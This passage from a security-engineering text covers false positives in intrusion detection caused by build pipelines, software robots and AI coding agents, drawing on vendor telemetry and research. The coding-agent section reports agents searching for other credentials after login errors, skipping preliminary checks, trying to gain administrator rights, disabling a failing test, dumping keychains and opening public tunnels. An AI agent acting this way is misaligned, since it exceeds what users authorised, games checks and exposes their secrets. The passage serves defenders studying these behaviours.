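A build pipeline starts when a developer changes code or on a schedule, so its activity tends to follow the developers' working day, with extra bursts before a release. The job runs under a service account or, in AWS, usually under a role, a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily. Songer (2021), in *AWS STS AssumeRole Misuse*, published a rule that matches activity under any such role and lists Terraform among its false positives. Cloud automation normally gets its permissions through roles, so the rule mostly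 matches ordinary operation, and Songer rated it low severity.

A typical build job does several things that would be alarming on an accountant's laptop. It starts on a machine with an unfamiliar name and address. It downloads code from the internet and runs it immediately, as malware does after the first infection. It reads passwords and keys from a central store. If the job deploys the finished software, it may also create servers and roles, and an intruder might create a role to regain access later.

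The new names cause false positives in "first seen" rules, which fire when an account or machine appears for the first time. AWS identifies each session under a role by a string that includes a session name. *AWS IAM Assume Role Policy Update*, by Isai, changed one of Elastic's rules because this string was different each time a program took on the role, which made every session look like a new identity. The revised rule uses the account, user name and role name instead. If a pipeline runs 200 jobs a day under one role, a rule keyed to the full string could fire 200 times a day, while a rule keyed to the role would fire once.

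Even a rule that fires only once for each new role in an account can produce many alerts. detection.fyi's *AWS STS AssumeRoot by Rare User and Member Account* describes a rule that detects programs obtaining temporary top-level access to one of a company's AWS accounts. It fires once whenever an automation role is new to an account, so a company that introduces a maintenance job across 50 accounts should expect 50 alerts, perhaps all on the same evening.

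Session names also affect rules based on counts. Elastic's discovery rule groups calls by the same identity string, so it counts parallel jobs under one role separately if their session names differ. Three jobs that each make three kinds of call stay below the limit, although the role has made nine in total. An intruder can stay below the limit in the same way by opening several sessions.

Reading secrets in bulk is probably the hardest of these habits to excuse. Elastic's *AWS Secrets Manager Rapid Secrets Retrieval* (2024) fires when one identity reads 20 or more different secrets in a short time. Elastic calls this "highly unusual" in the rule's guide, but also tags the rule "Noise: High" and lists build pipelines, configuration tools and newly started applications as harmless causes. These descriptions are compatible because few identities in a company ever read that many secrets at once,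 but a pipeline that does may do so on every run.

Which secrets were read matters more than how many. A pipeline that deploys an online shop may need the shop's database password, but it doesn't need the payroll system's. The guide recommends reviewing the full list of secrets and asking the application's owner whether a deployment or migration explains the access.

After a burst of discovery calls, Elastic tells analysts to search the surrounding 30 minutes for new access keys, role changes and reads of stored data. These are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a deployment can do all of them too. The build server's log is better evidence because it shows which code change started the job, when, and on which machine. A company can also put the job number in the session name, so that analysts can find the job from the same string that made the first-seen rule unreliable.

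### Software robots that log in as people

Some RPA robots run on an employee's computer, under the employee's account, when the employee starts them. Others run unattended, started by control software on a schedule or when work arrives in a queue, and log in with accounts that often have the same form as a person's.

A software robot works through windows and buttons, so it leaves the traces of a user at a desk. Windows records an interactive or remote-desktop login, and the business application records that someone opened a customer file and changed a field. Network records show a workstation connecting to the application's server. Elastic's discovery and secrets guides don't list software robots among their harmless causes, which is unsurprising because those rules use cloud logs and a robot mostly works inside business applications.

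Suppose a robot checks supplier invoices between one and three in the morning and opens 300 supplier records, one every 24 seconds. A clerk could keep up that pace for a while, so a speed rule might not fire. A breadth rule with a threshold of 100 different records in an hour would fire, because the robot opens 150. To an analyst, this activity looks like somebody with a stolen password copying the supplier database at night.

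Analysts should first check the source machine, because an unattended robot normally runs on a known host. The control software's job record is more useful, since it shows how much work the robot had. If the queue held 300 invoices, opening 300 records is consistent with the job, but opening 3,000 calls for further investigation, even if the account, machine and hour are all correct. A robot that an employee starts is harder to identify, because it runs on the employee's own machine and account.

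### Separating automated events from human ones

Researchers have tried for more than a decade to remove automated events from network data before looking for intruders. In *Filtering automated polling traffic in NetFlow data*, Heard, Rubin Delanchy and Lawson looked for polling, where a program contacts a server at regular intervals to check for updates. They studied one busy computer at Imperial College London over 97 days.

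For each server that the computer contacted, they took a week of data and marked every second as 1 if there was a connection and 0 if there was none. A Fourier transform then measured how strongly the series repeated at each frequency f, giving a value S(f). Their test statistic was the largest value divided by the sum of all of them:

g = max S(f) / Σ S(f)

If a program connects every minute, a single frequency stands out and g is large. A standard test gives the probability that a value that large would arise by chance. For example, the computer's connections to one Dropbox server repeated about every 56 seconds.

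A computer made 176 connections to a digital library in three sessions of a second or two each, 64 and 48 seconds apart. Counting the connections in each second made these sessions look like a strong 16-second rhythm. Marking each second as 1 if it had any connections and 0 if it had none prevented this error.

Servers with periodic traffic accounted for 2,163,936 of the computer's 2,644,780 connections, or 82 percent. The remaining connections were concentrated in working hours, as human activity would be. But Heard and colleagues point out that malware also contacts its controller at regular intervals. A test for periodic traffic would also misclassify many build jobs as human activity, because they run when developers change code, which doesn't happen on a fixed schedule.

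*Statistical Modelling of Computer Network Traffic Event Times* (2017) avoided the problem for logins by keeping only interactive ones, which it could link to a person at a computer. A software robot that opens a desktop session would still pass as a person.

Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021), in *Hopper*, built a lateral-movement detector around 15 months of logins at Dropbox, and their filter is close to what a company could use today. They described each login by its source machine, destination machine and account. A combination became a candidate for removal if it met three conditions:

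- It occurred more than 24 times as often as there were days in the data, which is at least the rate of an hourly job.
- It appeared on at least half of the days.
- Its account name belonged to no employee.

The security team then reviewed the candidates. About 30 combinations accounted for more than 16 million of 19.5 million logins. Most were routine jobs, such as copying a code repository to regional servers, run under accounts with permission to do little else.

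The monthly update would fail the first two conditions. Its management server logs in to each of the 400 servers once a month, so it produces 400 rare combinations. A robot whose account matches an employee's would fail the third condition.

Hopper handled some irregular automation with separate rules. To recognize the scripts that set up laptops, it checked for an administrator's account, a dedicated setup server and a dedicated part of the network. It identified other service accounts by checking that the username matched no employee and that the account had logged in from more than ten machines. It also ignored single-step logins from any machine less than a week old. That may have suited Dropbox in 2019, but at a company whose build machines last only ten minutes, it would exempt every single-step login from those machines.

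With these filters, Hopper detected 309 of 327 attacks, all but one of them simulated, and raised about nine false alerts a day. Ho and colleagues designed it to detect attackers who log in to each machine by hand, and they excluded malware that spreads by itself. An AI agent that logs in with stolen passwords would leave similar records, but their test didn't measure how well Hopper would detect one.

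Later work shows that filtering the test data can make a detector look better than it is. Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, reviewed studies that used the Los Alamos data. Some researchers left out the accounts that computers use, or the accounts built into Windows. Others kept only logins that used NTLM, the older Windows login method that the test attackers used, but a defender can't know in advance which method an intruder will choose. Larroche also notes that intruders can use computer accounts to move between machines and that PsExec can run commands under a built-in account.

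Larroche restored the missing events and retested three well-known detectors under the same conditions. The best detector's average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) fell from 32 percent to 0.09 percent. Its score for ranking attacks above harmless logins barely changed, going from 99.8 to 98.4 out of 100. Average precision fell much further because of the low base rate, with only 702 malicious events among about 370 million in the full test. Hopper was not among the three detectors, and its filter was narrower than those Larroche criticizes because it removed particular combinations that people had approved instead of whole classes of account.

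Any filter will discard some evidence. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026), a system that writes network detection rules from recordings of malware, first removes background traffic such as update checks and clock synchronization. Its developers ran 981 harmless programs to learn what that traffic looks like. The filter removes 88.8 percent of the background connections, but it also removes 2.0 percent of the connections that matter for security.

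### Building an inventory of automation

A filter such as Hopper's shows which activity is automated, but the analyst also needs to know whose it is. An automation inventory records this for each job. For the monthly update, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Windows server team | The team merges with another |
| Account | The update service account | Someone borrows the account for a different script |
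| Schedule | Second Sunday of the month, 02:00–04:00 | An urgent patch goes out on a Wednesday |
| Source machines | One management server | A new office gets its own |
| Expected targets | 400 Windows servers | The company adds 30 more |

The company can start with the lists it already has. Build servers list their pipelines, RPA control software lists its robots, and the cloud provider lists every role. These lists leave out scripts that someone set up on a spare machine years ago. Those scripts may appear in the telemetry, so the company should also search it for accounts that match no employee and for repeated combinations of source, destination and account. Like the trial period for a new rule, the search has to cover more than a month, and preferably include the end of a quarter.

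The lists and the telemetry won't agree. Activity in the telemetry that is on no list is either forgotten automation or an intruder, and is worth investigating in both cases. A job on a list that never appears in the telemetry may no longer run, in which case the company can disable its account. It may also run somewhere the company doesn't monitor.

A full inventory of machine identities may be impractical. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of 2,930 security leaders by a company that sells identity security products, reports an average of 109 machine identities per human identity, 79 of which it attributes to AI agents. At that ratio, a company with 1,000 employees would have 109,000 machine identities, and spending one minute on each would take one person about a year of full-time work.

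The figure is uncertain, since BetaNews' *Machine identities outnumber humans 40,000 to one* (2025) reports a ratio more than 300 times higher from Sysdig, another security vendor. The two companies are probably counting different things. But a few jobs can account for most of the activity, as the 30 combinations at Dropbox did. It makes sense to start with whatever causes the most alerts, then add the accounts with the most powerful permissions, even if they trigger few alerts.

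### Why the inventory goes stale

Automation changes whenever somebody opens an office, replaces a server or edits a script, and the person making the change is rarely the one who maintains the inventory. For example, one of Hopper's two detection methods produced 2,216 false alerts over 396 days. About 920 of them (41.5 percent), or more than two a day, came from administrators setting up laptops. Hopper had a rule to filter out this activity, but these alerts got through because the rule didn't cover one remote office.

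Wrong records also cause missed attacks. Hopper missed 18 of the 327 attacks, and in nine of those cases the data had the wrong owner for a machine or the wrong machine type (server or employee's computer). When Ho and colleagues substituted the correct information from more current Dropbox databases, Hopper could detect all nine.

Respondents to Palo Alto Networks' survey expected their machine identities to increase by 77 percent within a year, according to Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*. If they are right, an inventory that is complete today but not updated will cover at most 56 percent of the identities a year from now.

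Few companies have automated the upkeep. In a survey by ManageEngine, which sells identity management software, only 12 percent of respondents reported automated management of machine identities from creation to removal, and many relied on ad hoc tracking or periodic reviews (Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure*). In the same survey, 80 percent of top leaders believed their company tracked dormant and ownerless machine accounts, but barely half of practitioners confirmed it (CIO Influence). A manager may therefore give an analyst a more optimistic answer about whether the inventory is current than the people who run the jobs would.

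## Reading alerts caused by AI coding agents

An inventory of automation works best for jobs with a fixed schedule and a fixed list of targets, and a coding agent has neither. It usually runs under the developer's own account, starts when the developer starts work, and chooses its commands as it goes. An analyst who gets an alert from a developer's laptop therefore has no job record to compare it with, and the commands can look like an intruder's.

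### Why a coding agent resembles an intruder

When a coding agent can't log in, it reads the error message and decides what to do next, whereas a script can try only the alternatives its author foresaw. The agent may open a command shell, list the files on the machine, read the configuration and look for another way to log in. A human intruder on an unfamiliar machine does much the same, because the intruder doesn't know what is there either.

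Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. One agent hit a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Another tried to deploy software, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with a flag that skips the check. Anthropic calls this behavior "overeager", meaning that the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. Telemetry records the search for tokens but not its helpful purpose, and many intruders search for tokens too.

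Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured how long agents keep trying. They gave eight AI models software bugs to fix and, in some runs, added an obstacle that only outside help could remove, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. After 7.5 steps on average, the agents had enough evidence that they were stuck. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0 percent of the runs used all 80 steps allowed.

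In one run, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder that belonged to the system administrator. By the fifth step, the system had refused the edit, and the agent had checked who owned the folder and tried and failed to change the permissions. The agent kept retrying. It tried to gain administrator rights and read protected credentials, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when its budget ran out. On a company laptop, the records of that run would look much like an intruder's attempt to take over the machine.

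Chen and colleagues found unsafe requests in 3.89 percent of the runs with such obstacles. These included guessing an administrator's password, reading protected credentials and weakening tests. The rate varied by model and reached 18.0 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The overall rate fell to 0.68 percent when the agents had a tool for asking a human for help, so a company can probably prevent some alerts by giving its agents such a tool.

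Agents don't always look for another route when an action is blocked. In a test described in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), they stopped and reported the problem in 44 of 45 runs. Both experiments used prepared tasks, so neither measures how often agents behave like intruders on company machines.

### A week of endpoint telemetry from Sophos

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (July 2026) shows which detection rules coding agents trip. The data come from Sophos' own endpoint detection product on customers' Windows computers over seven days in June 2026. Some of the product's rules block an action, while others silently record it. Sophos grouped the hits that AI agents caused by tactic, mostly using the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. It counted unique machines, so one agent repeating a command a thousand times doesn't dominate the result.

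| Tactic | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | Under 10% |
| Execution (running code) | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion (hiding from security software) | Under 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Command and control (contact with an attacker's server) | Under 4.1% | 34.0% |

The third-largest group of blocking hits, at 4.1 percent, has no ATT&CK category. In these cases, agents tried to run programs that few other computers had run before. A program that an agent has just compiled, for example, has no reputation. None of the programs in this group appeared malicious.

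The two columns differ partly because Sophos decides which rules block. Decrypting saved passwords is rare and dangerous enough to stop at once. Network calls and newly started processes are too common to block, so they appear mainly in the silent column. The 56.2 percent therefore doesn't mean that coding agents spend most of their time looking for passwords.

One rule accounts for 42.6 percent of the hits in the credential group. It detects programs that decrypt a browser's saved credentials through the Data Protection API, a Windows feature that encrypts data under a user's account and decrypts it for programs running under the same account. The browser can read its own saved data this way, but so can a password stealer the user started by mistake.

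In the case Sophos describes, a developer was running Claude Code with GStack, a popular pack of add-on skills. One skill, /browse, lets the agent operate a Chromium browser. Claude Code started the skill through a command shell, the skill started a helper program, and the helper started PowerShell. PowerShell then received encrypted data, had Windows decrypt it for the current user, and returned the result to the program that requested it.

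Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless browser automation but thinks the rule should have fired. The PowerShell command doesn't show its purpose, and a password stealer could use the same line. The analyst has to look at the programs that led to the command and at where the decrypted data went.

In a second case, which looks worse, Claude Code closed the browser's processes one by one, then ran a Python script that read the browser's credential stores. The same activity tree includes a command that lists logins in Windows Credential Manager. Sophos writes that this would have been enough to get one of its analysts on a call. The developer had started Claude Code with a flag that turns off its permission prompts, so probably nobody approved the individual commands.

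The third case shows an agent changing tools. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was trying to download and run a Python installer.

| Time | What Codex tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47:35 | Download with certutil, a Windows certificate tool | Blocked |
| 06:47:36 | The same download to a different file | Blocked |
| 06:57:44 | Several more variations with certutil | Blocked |
| 06:57:47 | Download with bitsadmin, a Windows file-transfer tool | Blocked by a different rule |

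Intruders often download their tools with certutil and bitsadmin because both come with Windows. Here, Codex was using them to fetch an installer from python.org, the official site, so the download was legitimate. Sophos notes that switching tools after a block used to separate a live attacker from a "dumb script", but harmless agents now do it routinely. The timing also looked like a person's, since the first two attempts came a second apart and the next came ten minutes later, as if someone had stopped to think. Codex may have been waiting for the developer or working on something else.

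In another case, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, used PowerShell to put a script in the Windows startup folder, which would have made it run at every login. Sophos blocked the action but couldn't determine what the script was for. The Hacker News points out in its report on the analysis that harmless agents, attackers' agents and hijacked agents now all take actions like these.

Only one of Sophos's examples is simply a fault in a rule. More than five years ago, the company wrote a rule to detect malicious PowerShell that disguises its commands with a particular text format. Coding agents now write PowerShell with similar formatting, so Sophos has narrowed the rule.

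The analysis can't show how likely a coding agent is to trigger a rule, because Sophos doesn't say how many machines ran agents without an alert. Sophos also omits the number of machines behind the percentages, and that number may be small. The smallest total that fits the published shares of blocking hits is 73, with 41 for credential access, 21 for execution and 3 for the unfamiliar programs, but larger totals also fit. Sophos describes the data as a "first-pass, short signal dump".

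### AI-related alerts in Intezer's data

Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from customers of Intezer, a company that sells automated triage. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43 percent, were related to AI tools. Fishbein divided these into three classes by the activity behind each alert.

| Class | Share | Approximate number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
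| Noise | 94.1% | 68,700 | A rule flags an AI company's installer as ransomware |
| Security risk | 5.8% | 4,200 | A coding agent runs with its permission prompts off |
| Real attack | 0.02% | 15 | A phishing email uses an AI company's name |

At this rate, a security team with 10,000 alerts a day, the low end of the industry range that Vallabhaneni and colleagues cite, would get about 43 AI-related alerts a day. Around 40 would be noise and two or three would be security risks. A real attack would appear about once every four months. Reviewing the 43 alerts at five minutes each would take more than three and a half hours a day.

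The number of AI-related alerts is rising quickly, but it's hard to tell exactly how quickly. Fishbein reports an increase of 685 percent, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026, but applies this figure first to AI's share of all alerts and later to the number of AI-related alerts. The difference matters because Intezer gained customers during that period, which would raise the number even if no company used AI more. Fishbein's conclusion also mentions 18-fold growth in six months without explaining how this fits with the 685 percent increase.

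The confirmed attacks were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies to appear credible, such as a fake invoice that mentioned a contract with Anthropic and a fake invitation to advertise through Google's Gemini. None came from an organization's own agents. Every alert about a coding agent running a password-stealing tool or opening a remote shell resulted from either a developer's legitimate work or a misfiring rule.

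This doesn't show that AI-driven intrusions are rare. Fishbein doesn't explain how Intezer identified the AI-related alerts, but one obvious method is to search for the names of known AI products. An intruder's agent that works from outside with stolen passwords and standard tools would leave no such name, and its alerts would be among the other 16.8 million.

One of Fishbein's examples also complicates Hutchins's proposal to isolate a machine automatically after credential dumping. Cursor started PowerShell, which used a Windows component to copy a process's memory to a file, probably because the agent was trying to debug something. The article lists this among the real attacks, although it describes no attacker. Automatic isolation would have interrupted a developer's work, but it may still have been worthwhile because it would have kept a file that might hold passwords on the machine.

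Alert severity was misleading. A single rule at a single customer produced 55 percent of all the AI-related alerts with a "critical" verdict. A developer's coding agent was setting up a command shell, and the rule flagged its use of Expand.exe, a Windows program that unpacks compressed files, as a sign that an intruder was copying tools between machines. Counting critical alerts without checking their source would have made the problem look about twice as large.

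For the noisiest rules, between 77 and 99 percent of alerts were benign. A ransomware rule flagged the genuine, validly signed installer for Anthropic's desktop program at several customers. In another case, Codex looked for a free port on the developer's computer, started a Python script there and saved its output to log files. A rule reported this as a possible remote shell, even though the commands were in plain text and the port search never left the machine.

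Such an alert can stop work altogether. A user on Google's developer forum, in a post titled *False Positive*, complained that SentinelOne's endpoint software was blocking Antigravity, Google's coding agent, as ransomware. The user's administrators refused to make an exception until SentinelOne cleared the program. The user blamed Antigravity's automated commands and rapid file changes, which is a plausible guess.

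The exception among the noisy rules was the one for ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades people to paste a harmful command into their own computer. Only 37 percent of that rule's AI-related alerts were benign. The rule fired on coding agents that developers had started with permission prompts off, not on a wave of ClickFix attacks. Intezer counts running agents without these prompts as a risk in its own right.

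Both companies' conclusions suit the products they sell. Sophos describes its detection rules as working exactly as designed, while Intezer, which sells automated alert handling, describes increasing noise. Sophos considers decrypting browser passwords or listing stored logins suspicious whoever does it, whereas Fishbein counts alerts about credential theft by coding agents as noise when the developer was doing legitimate work. The 94.1 percent figure therefore depends partly on what Intezer considers safe.

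### Harmless in intent but unsafe

The 5.8 percent that Intezer classes as security risks involve no attacker. A developer gave an agent a task, and the agent did something that exposed the company. In one case, an AI code editor used ngrok to open a tunnel from a laptop to the public internet. In another, an agent copied every secret in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file to get one stored token.

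When an agent reads stored credentials, how much it reads can matter more than why. Elastic describes a keychain command that prints Claude Code's own login token. The command could alarm an analyst, but it is documented behavior of the product. An agent that dumps the whole keychain to a file to get one token has a similar purpose, but it also exposes the developer's other passwords to any program that can read the file.

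The main risk in Intezer's data is the permission-bypass flag. A coding agent can ask the user before it runs a command or changes a file, but developers who tire of the questions can turn them off with --dangerously-skip-permissions in Claude Code or --yolo in Codex. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's bypass mode gives no protection against unintended actions or prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file take control of the agent. The company tells users to run the mode only in an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine, and lets administrators disable it.

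The flag that turns off prompts does no harm by itself. In every sample Fishbein examined, the developer was doing legitimate work. But Fishbein also cites a publicly documented supply-chain attack in which malicious code ran freely because someone had started a coding agent with the prompts off. Without prompts, a session that starts as a false positive can become an intrusion as soon as the agent reads a malicious file.

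According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, with the prompts off, as of June 2026. If a company's developers did the same, flagging every such session would produce 25 alerts per hundred sessions. Fishbein found that these sessions were also the largest single source of false positives, so the flag doesn't separate dangerous sessions from ordinary ones.

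Searching command lines for the flag can also miss sessions in which the developer selected bypass mode in a settings file. A similar flag, `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`, makes the mode available without turning it on. Elastic found that flag in a session that opened tunnels and installed programs to keep them running, but the flag alone couldn't show whether the developer had approved each step.

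Even when approval prompts are on, an approval is weak evidence that somebody checked the command. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of the prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The testers may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own code.

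Claude Code's defaults have changed since Sophos and Intezer collected their data. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on several of its plans in auto mode, where a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. By default, this model blocks public tunnels, commands that print live credentials, and attempts to start other agents with their safeguards off. Alerts for these actions may therefore have become less common among Claude Code users, although developers can still choose bypass mode.

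Auto mode doesn't stop every overeager action. In Anthropic's March 2026 test, the reviewing model let through 17 percent of 52 real cases. When the model blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task, so an analyst may still see the agent switch methods.

Experiments suggest that overeager behavior isn't limited to one company's agent. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy up a project, and three deleted an old file of secrets without being told to. In *SNARE* (2026), which covers 10,000 runs with four agents and five models, about one in five harmless tasks led to actions that the user hadn't authorized. In one task that involved moving data between systems, agents copied production passwords into files instead of referring to them indirectly. The experimenters wrote the tasks to provoke such behavior, so the rate in ordinary work is probably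 lower.

Authorization is harder to establish in these cases. When the company approves the monthly update, it approves everything the job does. With a coding agent, the company approves the program and the developer approves a task, but often nobody has approved the command that caused the alert. Asking the developer may not settle whether the activity was authorized. Fishbein notes that when users knew nothing about suspicious activity on their own machine, an attacker had probably taken it over. Now they may not know what their agent did, which is one reason Fishbein recommends running agents in isolated environments.

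An analyst who closes an alert caused by an AI coding agent as a false positive is right that there was no attack, but somebody still has to do work that the label doesn't show.

| What the agent did | What remains to be done |
|---|---|
| Installed a signed desktop program | Nothing |
| Opened a public tunnel to a laptop | Close the tunnel and check whether anyone used it |
| Copied the whole keychain to a temporary file | Delete the file, and replace the secrets if another program could have read it |
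| Ran with the permission prompts off | Turn the prompts on or move the agent to an isolated machine |

Microsoft's category for suspicious but expected activity doesn't fit either. Somebody may have expected the agent to read a token, but not to copy the whole keychain. If the analyst records the event as expected, the next analyst has a reason to ignore it when it happens again.

The label also affects how engineers later judge the rule. Suppose the ClickFix rule produces 100 alerts on coding agents and 37 are benign, as in Intezer's data. If only attacks count as correct alerts and none of the 100 was an attack, the rule's precision is zero, and an engineer has good reason to switch it off for coding agents. If unsafe behavior also counts, up to 63 of the alerts point to something the company should fix.

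## Learning what is normal from past activity

A baseline is a record of what one account or machine has done in the past. A speed or breadth rule applies the same limit to every account, but a backup account may move more data in an hour than an accountant does in a year. A detector that compares new activity with each account's baseline can ignore the nightly backup and still flag an accountant's account that suddenly moves as much data.

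The method goes back to the 1980s. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1986), Denning proposed searching a computer's records for abnormal use, on the hypothesis that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using it abnormally. Denning also listed harmless reasons for abnormal use, including new tasks, typing mistakes and software updates.

### Choosing what to measure

An engineer first decides whose behavior to record. NIDES, an early detection system, kept separate records for users, groups, remote hosts and the system as a whole, according to its developer, SRI. This choice determines how much history is available. A build machine that exists for ten minutes has no earlier activity to compare against, but the role its jobs run under may have years of it.

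The engineer next chooses what to measure. Denning distinguished counts of events (logins in an hour), the time between two events, and the amount of some resource that an action uses, such as pages printed. The engineer also chooses how finely to divide the day. Shorter periods separate night work from day work but leave fewer observations in each period. A 30-day month of records contains 720 hours, but only 30 of them start at 02:00.

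The detector then estimates the usual range. In Denning's simplest learning model, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of past values and flags a new value more than d standard deviations from the mean. Nobody has to know in advance what is normal, and each account gets its own range.

If a detector flags values more than d standard deviations from the mean, the number of false alerts depends on how the values are distributed. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most 1/d² of values fall outside that range, or 6.25 percent for d = 4. With 1,000 accounts and one value per account each hour, that allows up to 1,500 false alerts a day. If the values were normally distributed, there would be about 1.5 a day.

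For a volume, such as the gigabytes that account a copies during hour h of the day, a common score is

z = (log x − m(a,h)) / s(a,h)

Here x is the new amount, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the amounts for the same account at the same hour on earlier days. The logarithm helps because volumes tend to vary by factors rather than by fixed amounts.

A "never seen before" signal is simpler. For an account a and a value v, such as the name of a server,

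N(a,v) = 1 if a has no record with v in the learning period, and 0 otherwise

### A nightly backup measured both ways

Suppose a backup account copies about 300 GB between 02:00 and 03:00 and about 10 GB in each of the remaining hours. The nightly amount typically varies by 12 percent and the other amounts by 26 percent, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.1 in base-10 logarithms. The detector alerts when z is at least 4. The table compares a baseline for each hour with a single baseline for the whole day.

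| Activity | z, by hour | z, whole day |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backup, 300 GB at 02:00 | 0 | 4.5 (alert) |
| Backup of twice the usual size | 6.0 (alert) | 5.5 (alert) |
| Intruder copies data at 14:00, 150 GB in total | 11.8 (alert) | 3.6 |

The whole-day baseline flags the backup every night. The backup also inflates the standard deviation, so this baseline misses a theft at 14:00 that raises the volume to 15 times the usual amount. The hourly baseline catches the theft and doesn't flag the usual backup, but it does flag a harmless backup that doubles in size because somebody added a database.

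An intruder who knows the schedule can still avoid detection by stealing data while the backup runs. At 14:00 the hourly baseline triggers an alert once the total reaches 25 GB, which leaves room to steal 15 GB. At 02:00 the threshold is about 475 GB, which leaves room to steal 175 GB.

The novelty signal doesn't depend on volume. It doesn't fire as long as the backup account logs in to the same servers, and it fires once when the company adds a server. Rare jobs cause more trouble. The monthly update runs on the second Sunday, so runs are usually 28 days apart but 35 days apart about four times a year. If the learning period covers only the last 30 days, the previous run falls outside it after a 35-day gap, and all 400 servers count as new.

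Detectors often combine several such signals. *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a simple detector that scores each cloud event against the same account's past. With its example weights, a rare resource adds 0.15, a rare service 0.2, a rare type of event 0.1 and a rare client program 0.05. A burst of more than 50 events in five minutes adds 0.2. The detector reports any event that scores at least 0.5.

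A familiar build pipeline that works in bursts therefore scores 0.2 and triggers no alert, even though it might break a speed rule. A harmless new tool that is unusual in all four respects scores exactly 0.5 on its first call.

### A simulated company with labeled look-alikes

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, by Jérémy Canale, compares baselines with other detectors on the same data. Canale simulated a company modeled on what Google has published about its infrastructure, with 200 people, 343 laptops and workstations, and 23 services running on 166 machines. The simulated company produces about 415,000 events a day in 35 log sources, which range from program starts on laptops to database reads.

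The simulator adds 26 types of attack, such as an account connecting from an unknown device or a service reading whole tables of user data. Each 36-hour run contains 52 attacks and 40 to 55 harmless look-alikes, all labeled. The detectors learn for the first 12 hours and are scored only on what follows. The results are averages over ten runs.

The main measure is recall within ten false positives a day. Canale sorts a detector's alerts from highest score to lowest, goes down the list until the false positives exceed ten a day, and calculates the share of attacks found by then. This limit is fairly lenient. For 509 computers, it works out to about 20 false positives a day per thousand computers, two to four times the limit that *Hunting Compressed Kill Chains* recommends.

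| Detector | False positives a day, all alerts | Recall, all alerts | Recall within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Plain baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Fusion with a mild discount for common signals | 290 | 62% | 10% |
| Fusion with a strong discount (rarity-weighted) | 30 | 62% | 49% |

The signatures are 29 patterns of suspicious behavior that the detector checks against one event at a time. They find the most attacks if somebody reads every alert, but even when allowed 100 false positives a day, they find only 1 percent of attacks. Plain baselines cover 16 kinds of behavior and flag values that are new or far from the mean. They produce far fewer false positives than signatures, but still over 30 times the budget.

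The 49 percent is a little optimistic because setting the threshold at ten false positives requires labels, which a real team doesn't have. Canale also set the threshold on three runs and applied it unchanged to the other seven. Recall was 44 percent in that test, with an average of 8.7 false positives a day, but two of the seven runs exceeded ten.

The simulated employees are also much more alike than real ones, which could make baselines look better than they are. When Canale varied the employees' activity more realistically, recall within the budget hardly changed. The attack rate is even less realistic, at about 35 a day for 200 people, so the share of alerts caused by attacks in the simulation is a poor estimate of the share at a company that sees one attack in 100 days.

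### Discounting signals that fire often

In the table, fusion means combining signals from rules and baselines into one risk score r for each person, device or service. The score starts at zero, and each new signal with weight w raises it:

r → 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

Rarity weighting makes a signal count for less if its rule fires often:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here, s is the signal's own score, between 0 and 1, and f is the number of times the rule fires per day. The risk halves every six hours. The detector alerts when r reaches 0.7, if either two different signals contributed or one had a weight of at least 0.5.

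Suppose two rules both produce signals that score 0.8. One fires once a day, so its signal has a weight of 0.73, which is enough for an alert. The other fires 90 times a day, mostly on backups and similar jobs, so each of its signals has a weight of only 0.08. A backup that triggers this second rule five times in quick succession has a risk of 0.34, which is too low for an alert.

The two fusion rows in the table use the same signals, but the milder version divides by a number that grows only with the logarithm of f. The stronger discount cut false positives from 290 to 30 a day without reducing overall recall. Summing the signals instead found 2 percent of attacks within the budget.

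Fusion can also catch an attacker who does nothing very unusual in any one place. Canale created groups of three faint anomalies, a few hours apart, involving the same person or service. Rarity-weighted fusion found 70 percent of these groups, compared with 25 percent for signatures.

Learning what is normal depends on knowing which accounts and devices belong together. Without the list of device owners, the detector treated a person and their laptop as two entities that could each cause an alert, and false positives rose from 31 to 51 a day. Passing some of the risk between linked entities helped detect attacks that left traces in several parts of the system. In a version of the detector that also had exceptions for known harmless activity, this raised recall on such attacks from 62 to 81 percent within the same budget.

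With a six-hour half-life, a signal with a weight of 0.5 fades to about 0.03 after a day, so an intruder who waits a day between steps can avoid building up risk. An AI-driven intrusion that moves quickly can't. A longer half-life would preserve more of the signal, but in the simulation, increasing it from one hour to 24 raised false positives from 9.7 to 120 a day and cut recall within the budget from 56 to 33 percent.

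### Volume baselines that account for the hour

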